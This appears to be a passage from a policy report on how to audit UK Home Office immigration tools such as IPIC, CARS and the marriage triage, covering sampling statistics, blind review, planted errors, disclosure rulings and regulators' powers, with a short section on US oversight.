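Tax authorities have more practical experience. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of roughly 15,000 tax returns a year, as well as returns it considers suspicious. It trains one of its main risk models on the random audits alone, so its choice of suspicious returns doesn't feed back into that model.

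Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, tested whether one set of audits could both recover tax and measure underpayment. Their method sorts returns into bands by predicted underpayment, chooses a band at random with higher bands more likely, and then picks a return at random within it. They simulated 600 audits a year using results from real random audits between 2006 and 2014:

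| Selection | Tax recovered | Average error in estimated underpayment | Audits that changed little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Random only | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

The mixed method recovered about 5% less than always choosing the highest predictions, though the difference may be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues prove that its estimate of underpayment is right on average. A single estimate can still be far off, because the estimates varied by about 31% between runs, compared with 9% for the highest-predictions method and 15% for random audits.

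Henderson and colleagues found that always auditing the tax returns with the highest predictions recovered more tax than any other method they tried, which seems to contradict the insurance simulation. They suggest that the audits were varied anyway, because the model made errors and tax returns changed from year to year, but warn that this accidental variety may not be enough in a larger population. They also started every method with two years of random audits.

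Random investigations would find less in immigration work than in tax, because fraud is probably much rarer than underpaid tax. In the example of 10,000 files, an authority could drop the 100 lowest-ranked flagged files and check 100 files at random from the 9,100 that remain. If the dropped files contained 6 breaches and the random check found about one, officers would find 115 breaches in total instead of 120. They would learn little in the first year, because one breach in 100 files would be consistent with anything from a handful of breaches to about 500 among the 9,100. Five years of similar samples would narrow that range to roughly 30 to 210, if the tool and the population stayed the same.

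The checks also burden the people chosen, about 99 in 100 of whom would have done nothing wrong. The burden comes mostly from interviews about their marriages, since a quick look at a file hardly affects them. Officers could reduce it by interviewing only those whose files looked suspicious, but they would then miss any fraud that only an interview reveals and underestimate how much the tool misses.

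## Methods for auditing a tool and its use

Random checks of unselected files give an authority a rough idea of what its tool misses. They don't reveal a mistake in a rule, an officer who accepts everything, or an interview that should never have taken place. In a full audit, auditors establish what the tool is for, obtain a record of what it did, test the tool, test how officers use it, and measure what happens to people afterwards. The authority should also commit itself beforehand to correcting or withdrawing the tool if certain results come back. (The next section covers who can compel an authority to allow any of this.)

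### Purpose and alarm levels

According to the *Inspection framework* of Britain's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), inspections start with what a function is for and how the Home Office will measure its success. An audit of a tool should start the same way. A purpose such as "prioritise cases" is too vague to test, but an auditor can test "recommend a voluntary return interview only for people who could leave within three months" by counting how many of the people interviewed had an appeal pending or no passport.

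The stated aim also determines what counts as failure. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) reports that the Home Office dropped its tagging tool, the EMRT, in August 2023 because it had too little evidence that the tool made the work more efficient. That's a fair reason, but a tool that saved time while keeping tags on the wrong people would have passed the same test.

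An alarm level has to be a specific number. Managers in one unit that uses IPIC must report when officers reject too many recommendations, but the guide doesn't specify how many is too many. If officers normally reject 6%, the authority could investigate any rule for which they reject 20 or more, or 4 or fewer, of 200 recommendations. The lower alarm is meant to catch an office that has begun to accept everything. If nothing was wrong, the upper alarm would still go off about 2% of the time and the lower one about 0.6%. An authority that checked 40 rules a month would therefore get about one false alarm a month, which is tolerable.

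If the authority chooses these numbers after seeing the results, it can decide that whatever it found was acceptable.

### What the log should contain

For each file, auditors need the version of the rule, its input values, its output, the file's place in the queue and the filters in force at the time. For each review, they need to know who opened the file, when and for how long, what the officer answered and why, and what then happened to the person. They need the same details for at least a random sample of the people the tool did not recommend.

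Staff can look up which actions IPIC has recommended for a person, whether a manager allocated each recommendation to a work group, its current status and the date that status changed. Managers can also produce reports on activity over periods of up to six months and filter them by rule. The published manuals do not make clear whether IPIC records the order in which officers saw files, the time they spent on each, or the filters a manager had set.

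Old recommendations are hard to check because the Home Office keeps them longer than the personal data that went with them. An auditor in 2028 could see that IPIC recommended an interview in 2026, but not the facts it relied on. The main casework databases would still hold the person's file, but officials would have changed it since. One compromise would be to keep a complete dated copy of one file in every hundred, chosen at random, and delete it after the audit.

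Even a good log can mislead. An officer may leave a file open for ten minutes while making tea.

### Replaying old files

To test a rule, auditors can run a dated set of old files through it, change one thing, run the files again and list every file whose output changed. For example, changing a threshold from 90 days to 60 shows how many people's treatment depends on that threshold. If auditors add a pending appeal to every file, the tool should stop recommending return interviews, so any recommendations that remain point to a missing exclusion.

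Comparing totals isn't enough to show how many people a rule change affects. If the old version of a rule recommends 200 people and the new version recommends 190, the totals differ by only 10, but the new version may have dropped 60 people and added 50, giving 110 people a different result.

Auditors can replay files through a trained model in the same way, but for the marriage triage they would have to change the suspected proxies for nationality rather than nationality itself. The Home Office says nationality isn't an input, so changing it would leave the result the same whether or not another factor was acting as a proxy.

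Replaying files can also show that a tool no longer follows published policy. The Home Office replaced its withdrawn visa-streaming tool with the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS), which sorts visit visa applications into complex and non-complex. ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations* (2023) found that CARS counted an applicant's travel over the previous seven years, while the policy specified five. The department said it had added two years to make up for the pandemic. The inspectors accepted that the department could change its criteria, but said it had to update the policy and consider the effect on equality. They noticed the difference in case notes, but running the same files through the written policy would also have exposed it.

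Replays don't reveal wrong data, because both versions of a rule use the same blank field. For CARS, staff type in some details by hand and convert foreign incomes into pounds. One official who decided applications told the inspectors that he or she had "no faith" in the output because of errors at this stage. Auditors therefore need to compare a sample of the recorded values with the original documents. A replay also can't show whether the recommended steps were sensible.

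### Comparing nationalities stage by stage

A difference between nationalities can arise in the rule, in the manager's filter or in the officer's answer, so auditors should calculate rates at each stage. In the earlier example, one nationality accounted for 400 of 5,000 recommendations, or 8%. After the manager applied a filter, it accounted for the whole of that week's list. Auditors who compared only recommendations would have missed this, while those who compared only completed interviews would have seen the difference but could have wrongly blamed the rule.

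The main obstacle is getting enough files. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between fail rates of 10% and 20%, auditors need about 200 files from each nationality. If the rates are 10% and 15%, they need nearly 700. Some nationalities in the Home Office's marriage assessment had fewer than 500 couples, so an auditor might find no clear difference without being able to rule one out. Combining files from several years would help if the tool had not changed during that time.

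Different rates don't establish unfairness by themselves, so auditors would also need to run the outcome test.

### A second officer who doesn't see the recommendation

ICIBI's inspectors sampled 100 visa files for signs that CARS had influenced the decisions, and found none in 81. In the other 19, the official's notes mentioned taking account of the routing, which staff said was standard wording. Several officials also said they ignored the routing. This is weak evidence that CARS had no influence, because a person can follow a suggestion without noticing or writing it down.

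An authority can directly measure how much a tool's recommendations influence officers by taking 200 files in which the tool recommended a step and dividing them at random between reviewers who see the recommendation and reviewers who don't. If the first group chooses the recommended step in 94 of 100 files and the second in 75 of 100, seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 19 percentage points, give or take about 10. The authority shouldn't simply compare the second group's answers with those of the officers who first handled the files, because two officers often disagree anyway.

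Some of that increase may be justified, since the tool may have picked up a fact that the other reviewers overlooked. A panel with more time could judge all 200 files to find out. But no blind review will catch a mistake that everyone makes. If the database lacks the woman's hospital letter, or all the officers distrust people of her nationality, the reviewers and the panel may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

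### Planted errors

Auditors can also put files with deliberately wrong recommendations into the queue and count how many the officers reject. If officers reject 42 of 60, they catch 70% of the planted errors, and the true rate probably lies between 57% and 81%. If a blind review has found that 10% of the tool's real recommendations are wrong, and officers catch real errors as often as planted ones, about 3 in every 100 recommendations will be wrong and still get through.

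Planted files must look real but must not affect a real person. Caseworkers following IPIC's manuals check the main casework databases before responding to a recommendation, so an invented person would need records there as well. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the action until someone makes a separate entry, so an auditor could remove the planted file before then. This would need careful timing if the same officer accepted the recommendation and made the entry.

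The auditor can use matched files to test for selective adherence. Half the officers would see a file with a wrong recommendation about a man from one country, and the other half would see the same file with a different country on it. If officers rejected the recommendation much more often for one nationality, the other facts of the case could not explain the difference.

Officers may become more careful once they hear that some files are fake. This is arguably a benefit while the test continues, but it raises the catch rate above that of an ordinary month. The test also covers only the errors that auditors think to plant. If they test for missing appeals and medical letters, they learn nothing about how officers handle two records that the database has merged by mistake.

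### Queue position and workload

An auditor can use a log of officers' answers and the times they gave them to check whether officers reject fewer recommendations late in the day or when they have more files. For example, officers might reject 12% of the first ten recommendations they see each day and 5% of the last ten. This check takes little work because it needs no new reviews.

Fatigue would explain this, but so would the order of the files. If the tool puts the most urgent cases first, the later ones are different, and there may be less in them to object to. The authority could tell the two explanations apart by shuffling files of equal priority, which might need only a small change to IPIC's "get next" function.

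Workload may affect whether officials challenge a tool's classification. Junior officials at the visa centres had a target of 40 to 50 applications a day, or around ten minutes each in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If they thought CARS had wrongly classed an application as non-complex, they could pass it to a more senior colleague, but it then didn't count towards their target. An auditor could compare how often they passed applications on when they were behind target and when they were ahead.

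This method finds changes in deference, so it misses an officer who accepts everything from nine in the morning until five in the afternoon.

### What the Home Office's checks can show

In a 2023 reply to Privacy International, which the ICO later quoted, the Home Office said that it checks all data and rules once a year, using a random sample of data from a feature or rule. It hasn't published the sample sizes or the number of errors it found. Managers in its Data and Sanctions Team, which passes people's details to other departments so that they can withdraw services, told inspectors that staff took a *dip sample* of 100 cases a month to confirm that the rules were working correctly. According to ICIBI's *An inspection of the Home Office's use of sanctions and penalties*, this was part of a "triple lock" in which the rules selected cases, staff checked the sample, and staff then checked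 each match by hand before another department considered a sanction.

If 1% of cases are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of containing no errors, so the unit would get a clean result in more than a third of months. A clean result also doesn't rule out a higher error rate, since about one sample in twenty would contain no errors even if 3% of cases were wrong.

| Cases checked at random | Chance of finding no errors if 1% are wrong | Error rate that could still be true if none turn up |
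|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | Up to about 6% |
| 100 | 37% | Up to about 3% |
| 300 | 5% | Up to about 1% |
| 1,200 | Almost zero | Up to about 0.25% |

The bottom row shows a year of monthly samples added together. The monthly check is much better than it first looks if staff choose the cases at random and someone records the results and adds them up. If a manager only reads each month's result alone, the unit never learns more than the second row shows.

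These figures also assume that the checker spots every error. If they spot four in five, the chance of a clean month rises from 37% to 45%. In some IPIC guides, the manager sees the caseworker's decision and clicks a button to approve it, so the manager may defer to the caseworker as the caseworker deferred to the tool.

A sample from all cases is a poor way to find one bad rule. If 20 rules each produce the same number of cases, and one is wrong a fifth of the time while the others are always right, 1% of all cases are wrong. A monthly sample of 100 would include about five cases from the bad rule and about one error. A sample of 100 from that rule alone would contain about 20 errors. The annual check by rule is better for finding a bad rule, if its samples are large enough. But if a rule goes wrong at a random point in the year, the next annual check is six months away on average.

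Neither check necessarily tests whether a rule is good. If staff only confirm that a rule was applied as written, a badly chosen condition will pass every time.

### Reading files that nobody selected

Inspectors have found missed cases by reading files that staff had set aside. In ICIBI's *An inspection of the Intelligence Management System* (2014), John Vine, then chief inspector, reported that staff had marked some allegations in his sample as having no value when they could have investigated them.

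Small samples are a problem because they contain few breaches. At a base rate of 2%, 50 random files include one breach on average, and 36% of such samples include none. Breaches are even rarer among the files a tool has not flagged. In the example of 10,000 files, the 9,000 unflagged ones contain 80 breaches, so auditors would need to read about 1,125 to find ten. One office reading 50 a month would need almost two years. Five offices that used the same rules and pooled their results would need less than five months.

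Auditors can find more breaches by *stratifying* the sample, which means dividing the files into groups and sampling each separately. Suppose that 1,000 of the unflagged files fell just short of the tool's threshold and contain 50 of the 80 missed breaches. If auditors read 100 of these and 100 of the other 8,000, they can expect to find about five breaches, compared with fewer than two in 200 files chosen from all 9,000. The extra breaches help auditors learn what kinds of case the tool overlooks, but their estimate of the total number missed will be only about a tenth more precise, because most of the uncertainty concerns the larger group.

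Random interviews would burden people whom nobody suspects, but an auditor can often check compliance with a written rule by reading the case file. For example, if IPIC failed to recommend help with a voluntary return to someone who had asked for it, the request should be on file. The auditor still sees private information, so the authority should limit who reads the files and what they may copy.

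To estimate how much fraud a desk review of random files misses, auditors can mix in old files of marriages that interviews showed to be shams, with the interview records removed. If the reviewers recognise 12 of 40, they catch about 30%, so each sham they find in the random files represents roughly three. This method requires no interviews with couples chosen at random, but the estimate is rough and assumes that undiscovered shams look like the ones officers have already discovered.

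### Measuring the effect on people

Auditors also need to follow cases to the end, because they cannot tell from a recommendation's accuracy alone whether it did harm. They could count interviews with people who turned out to have permission to stay, detentions that ended in release, and decisions reversed on appeal.

In its inspection of sanctions and penalties, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) compared how often fines for illegal working were overturned when they came from data matching and when they came from enforcement team referrals. The Home Office had matched known immigration offenders against payroll tax records and written to their employers. If the match was still there three months later, it considered a fine. Between 2015 and 2019 it issued 2,344 fines this way, and 22.4% were later overturned. For fines that followed a referral from an enforcement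 team, the figure was 8.7% between 2014 and 2019. ICIBI thought the higher rate pointed to problems with the data or the matching.

That's a reasonable conclusion, though the comparison isn't perfect. Officers who visit a workplace can gather evidence there, which would make their fines harder to overturn even if the matching were accurate. Reversals also include only the mistakes that someone contested. The department sent 37,103 letters, and the figures don't include workers who lost their jobs because a nervous employer acted on an incorrect letter.

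To find out whether a tool improves on the old method, the authority needs a comparison group. It could introduce the tool in half its offices, chosen at random, and wait six months before extending it to the others. Suppose returns rise from 40 to 46 per 1,000 files in the offices with the tool, and from 40 to 45 in those without it, perhaps because a country has begun accepting its citizens back. The tool then accounts for about one extra return per 1,000 files rather than six.

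The Home Office introduced IPIC in stages, piloting three rules in 2016 and again in 2018, and adding more from 2019. The published accounts of these stages don't describe a comparison group. At the Croydon visa centre, staff found 80 to 100 forgeries in one week among applications that CARS had sent for extra checks, notably more than before the tool was introduced. This is encouraging, but extra checks on any applications would probably have found more forgeries.

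The department also planned to run the EMRT alongside a new IPIC module for tagging before choosing between them. Running both tools on the same people shows where their recommendations differ, but not which tool gives better results, because each person either keeps the tag or doesn't, and the department can observe only the outcome of that decision.

A staged roll-out has limits too. With six offices, a new manager in one could affect the results as much as the tool. Rare harms, such as the detention of a citizen, may not occur in six months.

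### An outside audit of the visa-routing tool

The inspection of CARS is the closest published British example of an outside audit. CARS appears to use set criteria and risk profiles, so it is more like IPIC than a learned fraud score, but it determines which visa applications get closer scrutiny. The inspectors visited the centres in Croydon and Liverpool, watched staff at work, held focus groups and read case notes. They also drew their own random sample of 100 from the roughly 6,300 applications that arrived on 1 November 2022. Drawing their own sample matters because the inspectorate's framework gives the organisation under inspection some choice over which documents to submit.

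CARS routed 99 of the 100 applications correctly, though the inspectors thought staff should then have moved three of those to the complex group. One error in 100 is consistent with a true error rate of anything from almost zero to about 5%. The inspectors judged each result against the tool's own criteria, so their check couldn't show whether applications in the complex group were riskier.

The visits revealed problems that an auditor would have missed by replaying the files or examining the CARS software alone. Staff in one centre ignored the tool when it rated applications from certain places as non-complex, because colleagues had often reclassified such applications. Another group of staff kept a digital notebook of warning signs that worked as an unofficial set of risk profiles. It included protected characteristics, and nobody had assessed its effect on equality. In one centre, officials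 had to refer first-time travellers from Africa to a senior caseworker, although the policy did not require this.

The inspectors also examined the department's own reviews of its decisions. Under its policy, reviewers were to check 10% of decisions each day, but they checked fewer when many new staff arrived. Reviewers had checked 16 of the 100 sampled applications, and the inspectors had concerns about the quality of two of these reviews. In one, they said, the reviewer had missed a mismatch between the reasons for a refusal and the rules it cited. The Home Office disputed part of this.

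Delay was the clearest effect on applicants. Of all the applications from that day, about 66% of those that staff moved from non-complex to complex took more than 15 working days, compared with 7.5% of those that stayed non-complex. Harder cases take longer, but handling them a second time also added to the delay.

In the foreword to the report, ICIBI criticised the lack of routine checks on whether the routing worked, and made five recommendations. On 20 April, about ten weeks after the inspectors sent their report, the Home Office (2023) replied that it had already carried out four of them and would complete the last by the end of the month. This is the department's own account of its progress.

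CARS was still in use in 2025. ICIBI's *An inspection of overstayers* found that the Home Office changed risk profiles when it saw abuse, but with a delay. The report also noted that officials can see when granting visas to a group has caused problems, but can hardly prove that a refusal was right. The department therefore has more evidence for tightening the profiles than for loosening them.

Later inspectors were less confident that the department follows up on their findings. ICIBI's *An inspection of administrative reviews*, which went to the Home Secretary in October 2025, described the department's approach to some recommendations as "a green light to delaying action" until they lost their value. The criticism wasn't specific to CARS. To learn whether the 2023 changes worked, someone would have to return to both centres and repeat the test on another 100 applications.

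## Disclosure, regulators and legal challenge

Parliament gave the inspectors who tested CARS the power to visit the visa centres and draw their own sample. Other people with reason to question a tool, such as someone it recommended for an interview, must ask the authority for documents, and the authority often refuses. Regulators and courts can overrule a refusal or order changes, but they have rarely done so for immigration tools.

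### Whether people could game published criteria

The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office that individuals and organised crime groups could evade enforcement by exploiting published details of how it identifies and sorts cases. Staff consider the same factors when they sort cases by hand, so publishing IPIC's rules would also reveal how they do that. The worry is realistic. If a rule leaves out anyone with a pending appeal, a person who knows this could lodge one hopeless appeal after another.

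Privacy International replies that people can game criteria only if the criteria affect what happens to them. That is a fair point about IPIC's influence on who faces enforcement, but publishing the criteria could still do harm.

The man whose request led to the 2024 decision notice argued that knowing what an algorithm recommends does not reveal how it does so. To lower their priority, he argued, people would also need to know the weight of each factor and be able to change the factors. This argument applies better to a trained model than to IPIC. Under a written rule, a person who fails one condition is excluded, so publishing a single condition could be enough to let people avoid being prioritised.

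The marriage triage combines eight factors, and Public Law Project (PLP) asked for the list of factors but not their weights. From the list alone, a couple couldn't be sure that an extra holiday together would change their result, though a couple in a sham marriage might still take one in the hope that it would.

Joe Tomlinson, the law professor who gave evidence for PLP, wanted officials to assess the risk for each criterion separately. The table does this for two of the marriage factors and three invented conditions of the kind IPIC might use:

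| Criterion | Could someone change it? | Likely effect of publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Age difference between partners | No | Organisers might match partners of similar ages |
| Number of shared trips | Yes, for the price of the flights | Some sham couples would travel |
| Missed reporting appointments | Yes, by attending | More people would attend, as the authority wants |
| No pending appeal | Yes, by lodging an appeal | More weak appeals and longer delays |
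| This week's filter for one town | Yes, by staying away | People might avoid a planned operation |

The filter is the most sensitive item in the table while the operation lasts, but much less so a year later. A department could therefore publish old filters and keep current ones secret.

Secrecy also works less well against organised fraud than against individuals. Suppose an organiser has arranged 60 sham marriages, and half of the couples have travelled together. If the Home Office extends the notice period for 3 of the couples who have travelled and 12 of those who haven't, the organiser can guess that travel matters. A genuine couple sees only its own result. Still, a published list would spare the organiser the time and risk of exposure that trial and error involves.

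### The rulings on the marriage criteria and IPIC

PLP requested the marriage criteria in November 2020. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* notes that building a working understanding of the tool took years of requests. The Home Office, the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal refused to release the remaining criteria.

In *Public Law Project and The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal read the secret criteria and concluded that people who knew them could adapt their behaviour or their answers to investigators. Public Law Project pointed out that three factors were already public and that the Home Office had not claimed this caused any harm. The tribunal replied that the other factors could still help people trying to subvert the system, and that separate pieces of information can reveal more in combination. It also held that the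 Home Office was "best placed" to assess the harm, which makes a refusal to disclose hard to challenge.

Reuben Binns, the computer scientist who gave evidence for PLP, explained that investigators could use a list of inputs to look for stand-ins for nationality, and results broken down by nationality to look for unequal effects. Neither check needs the weights. The First-tier Tribunal doubted that the list would help, because registrars' referrals could also cause indirect discrimination. The referrals are therefore worth examining too, but the list could still reveal discrimination. The Upper Tribunal dismissed PLP's further appeal in February 2024.

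The request about IPIC was made in October 2023. The Commissioner had to issue an information notice, a legal demand, before the Home Office would respond to his investigation and give him the withheld material. In his decision of 11 November 2024, he accepted, on the lower of two legal thresholds, that publishing the rest "would be likely" to harm immigration control. He found that the public interest in protecting immigration control outweighed the public interest in openness.

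The Information Commissioner's Office recorded the requester's argument about weights but did not answer it directly. The Home Office had given the Commissioner specific examples of harmful disclosures, which may answer the argument. Readers can't check this because he couldn't repeat the examples without revealing the withheld information.

In both disputes, the Home Office released information it had first withheld. It disclosed the age-gap and shared-travel factors during PLP's appeal, and more of IPIC's data protection assessment on the day it complied with the information notice. At least some of the original redactions were evidently wider than necessary.

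### Full access for an auditor and a summary for the public

The Commissioner and the tribunal both read secret material without making it public, so confidential access is practical. But they read it to decide whether publication would do harm, and neither tested whether the marriage criteria identify sham marriages or whether IPIC recommends the right people.

A security-cleared auditor could do that with full access to the rules, filters, logs and old files. The public would get a summary of what the tool is for, whether it uses written rules or a trained model, and what kinds of data it takes. The summary could also include how many people the tool selected, how often it was wrong, and the results by nationality. A sham couple couldn't learn how to pass from a published result such as a 20% fail rate for one nationality.

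The public would have to trust the auditor, and a firm that the department chose and could dismiss would not deserve much trust. Outsiders also notice things that an auditor might miss. An interpreter, for example, might know why honest applicants from one region use the same phrases. The auditor could take evidence from outsiders before starting, but those outsiders still couldn't check whether the auditor had understood them.

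### What British bodies can see and order

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Use on these tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Documents and data, by compulsory notice | Changes to unlawful data use, or an end to it | Compelled an answer about IPIC in 2024 |
| Borders inspector | Staff, offices and case files | Nothing, but can recommend changes | Tested CARS on 100 visa applications |
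| Information tribunals | Withheld documents, in private | Publication | Upheld the secrecy of the marriage criteria |
| High Court | Evidence from both sides | A fresh decision, or an end to an unlawful policy | No known judgment on IPIC or the marriage triage |

The Home Office also has to examine its own tools. The UK GDPR requires it to assess the data protection risks before any high-risk use of personal data, but it has no general duty to publish the assessment. The Equality Act 2010 requires it to consider how its policies might discriminate. The Act lets ministers permit some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration work, so PLP asked whether a minister had authorised the marriage tool to use nationality. The public has mostly seen these assessments through information requests, with parts blacked out.

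Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. The standard isn't limited to machine learning, so it can cover written rules like IPIC's. But departments may leave out details they could withhold under freedom of information law. After the two rulings, the Home Office could probably leave out the criteria that PLP and the IPIC requester wanted.

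The standard is also policy, not statute, so it is harder to enforce, and officials can easily set such policy aside. For example, according to the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, the Home Office confirmed in response to an April 2026 parliamentary question that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook for two asylum tools. In its explanation, the department cited their status as pilots. The tools summarise interviews and search country policy, and they don't select people for enforcement.

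The borders inspector's powers come from the UK Borders Act 2007. The inspector can examine how a tool works in practice and use individual cases as examples, but can't resolve individual complaints. Reports go to the Home Secretary, who lays them before Parliament and can remove material that would endanger national security or someone's safety. The inspector can't compel the department to accept a recommendation or carry it out on time.

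### The complaint about IPIC and the EMRT

Privacy International's complaint of 18 August 2025 could lead to stronger action. According to Computer Weekly, the group wants an enforcement notice to stop the Home Office from collecting and processing personal data through IPIC and the EMRT tagging tool in enforcement work. The Commissioner could also order narrower steps, such as a proper assessment of the EMRT or better information for the people whose data the tools use.

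Some of the complaint's grounds don't depend on how officers respond to recommendations. Privacy International argues that the law authorising the tools is not clear or accessible enough for people to foresee how the Home Office will use their data. It also argues that the department reuses information for a purpose incompatible with the original one. For example, a man who discloses an illness to get bail might not expect software to use that information when recommending an enforcement step. The Home Office could answer that using it protects him from an unsuitable recommendation, but it would still have to explain this use to him.

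An earlier complaint from the group did lead to action. About 18 months later, in March 2024, the Commissioner issued an enforcement notice and a formal warning over the GPS tagging of people who had arrived by small boat and other unauthorised routes. The Home Office had failed to assess how intrusive constant tracking was, or its effect on vulnerable people. The pilot scheme had ended about three months before the notice. At the same pace, a decision on IPIC and the EMRT would come in early 2027.

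As of November 2026, no decision on the complaint is known. Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the Commissioner was investigating, but this may mean only a preliminary screening. It later reported that the regulator, in a dispute about how it handles complaints in general, maintained that such screening legally counts as an "investigation". The regulator also claimed "exclusive discretion" over its resources. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* alleges that the regulator files complaints "for information purposes only" if it rates the harm as low or moderate. Good Law Project is campaigning against this system, and a complaint that may affect tens of thousands of people would presumably rank higher than most.

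In another complaint about the Home Office, 19 organisations wrote to the regulator in November 2025 asking it to investigate errors in electronic visas. The regulator opened a case in early December but was still considering the matter five months after the letter, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation* (2026).

Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* reports that John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June 2026 during a workplace investigation, and that his deputy took over temporarily. The government has since moved responsibility for the regulator to another department, and a review of the regulator's culture and governance continues. The regulator can still issue a ruling, but a temporary head may be reluctant to challenge the Home Office.

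The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the regulator wider enforcement powers, according to Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026). Under the Act, the Commissioner can require an organisation to commission a report from an approved expert. This power is close to the proposal for a cleared auditor, and the Commissioner could use it for IPIC without publishing any of the tool's rules.

### The Open Rights Group's report and the Home Office's reply

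The Open Rights Group published *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) on 27 October 2026. The report lists IPIC and the marriage triage among a growing number of immigration tools that "operate in near-total secrecy". It recommends strict regulation of high-risk systems before the government uses them, stronger freedom of information laws, a narrower definition of national security and a robust public register.

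The clearest example of the problem is Cerberus, a Home Office border project for identifying potential threats. According to a passage of the report quoted in the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system*, outsiders can't find out whether Cerberus uses written rules or machine learning. Auditors need to know this to choose a test, and disclosing it seems unlikely to help smugglers.

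The Commissioner and the tribunal, however, relied on exemptions for crime prevention and immigration control, so a narrower definition of national security wouldn't have changed the two rulings. To affect cases like these, Parliament would have to amend those exemptions or require authorities to show the likely harm from disclosing each criterion.

The report's summary also groups IPIC, a set of written rules, with AI tools. If a new law covered only AI, the Home Office could argue that IPIC was exempt.

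*ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, a UA.News article relaying coverage in *The Guardian*, reports the department's reply that AI doesn't replace human decisions and that trained staff decide asylum claims. The Home Office also said that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. As relayed, the reply mostly concerns asylum and does not mention IPIC's rules or the marriage criteria. Published results would be useful if they included error rates and how officials measured them.

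### A wrongly flagged person in Britain

In a hypothetical case, a woman has lodged an appeal, but nobody has entered it in the database. IPIC recommends an interview about her return, an officer accepts the recommendation, and she gets a letter.

A person selected by one of these tools probably wouldn't learn that a tool had picked them. The Justice Gap's *Migrants’ rights campaigners call for end to use of ‘robo-caseworker’ AI tool* reports that Privacy International has criticised a system in which people may not know that an algorithm processed their information, let alone that it led to a mistake. In the Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026), Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, says that people in the asylum system need to know when officials used AI in their case and to have a chance to challenge its output.

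A legal opinion on asylum tools supports the case for notice. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that in March 2026 three barristers concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful, particularly where it didn't tell applicants it was using AI. The Open Rights Group commissioned the opinion, and no court has to follow it. An invitation to an interview is also less serious than the refusal of an asylum claim, so the reasoning might not apply to this woman's case.

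Her quickest remedy is to tell the officer about the appeal and ask the Home Office to correct her record. That could stop the interview, but the faulty process would still affect the next person whose appeal is missing from their record.

If she wants to know why she was chosen, she can make a subject access request for the data the Home Office holds about her. The Commissioner suggested this in the IPIC notice. The Home Office can withhold some data if releasing it would be likely to prejudice immigration control. Under rules in force since March 2024, it must weigh that risk against her rights in each case, and must usually tell her that it has withheld something.

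The tribunal thought that people could also use Article 15(1)(h) of the UK GDPR, which gives access to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. But that right mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and the tribunal described the marriage process as "not solely automated". The woman may therefore have no right to the tool's logic unless she can show that an officer didn't properly review her case, and the Home Office holds the records she would need to show this.

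Since 19 June 2026, she has also had a statutory right to complain about data protection directly to the Home Office. If its answer doesn't satisfy her, she can go to the Information Commissioner. The law firm Mills & Reeve lists possible outcomes, including a finding that the organisation complied with the law and a requirement that it take further steps. She can also ask for a review. But the screening system might rate one mistaken interview as minor harm, even if the same fault affects hundreds of people.

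She could challenge the tool itself through judicial review, in which the High Court decides whether an official decision was lawful. She would have to start promptly, and normally within three months. If the Home Office took four months to tell her that the tool was used in her case, she would probably need the court's permission to bring a late claim. PLP can bring a general challenge without waiting for someone to learn that the tool was used in their case. In its case against the marriage tool, PLP also argued that the secrecy breaches data protection law, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Marriages involving Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians are disproportionately investigated, PLP says* (2023).

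### The United States

Americans can look up many of ICE's tools in the annual inventories of AI uses that federal agencies must publish under a 2020 executive order and a 2022 law. The public learned from the DHS inventory that the department had retired the Hurricane Score. But agencies write their own entries, and the one for ELITE left out the map. An AI inventory also doesn't have to include tools that use only written rules.

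Memorandum M-25-21, the White House policy of April 2025, requires agencies to do more for high-impact systems. They must:

- test the system before using it and assess its impact
- monitor it for problems and train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer consistent remedies or appeals where appropriate
- consult users and the public

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and are supposed to stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply. However, pilots can qualify for an exemption, and the memorandum excludes national security systems. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

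DHS didn't need a waiver for ELITE because it had decided the tool wasn't high-impact. Even a high-impact label may not give people a way to appeal. DHS classed the Hurricane Score as rights-impacting under the earlier policy, but the people scored still had no way to appeal.

Privacy law covers more tools than rules that depend on how an agency classifies its AI. Under section 208 of the E-Government Act of 2002, an agency must conduct a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people, and publish the assessment if practicable. An adequate assessment of ELITE would have to cover the map, the address scores and the data from health and immigration agencies.

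The duty is hard for outsiders to enforce. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that EPIC, a privacy group, could not sue over missing privacy assessments for a census question because it had not shown that it or its members would suffer the kind of harm required for standing.

DHS also has internal watchdogs, but it has weakened them. In March 2025, it moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and of two immigration ombudsman offices. After advocacy groups sued, the department said the offices would continue to perform the duties required by statute. The offices could stay open and still have too few staff to investigate a complicated app. The Inspector General is more independent and can examine records and publish findings, but can't order ICE to change a tool.

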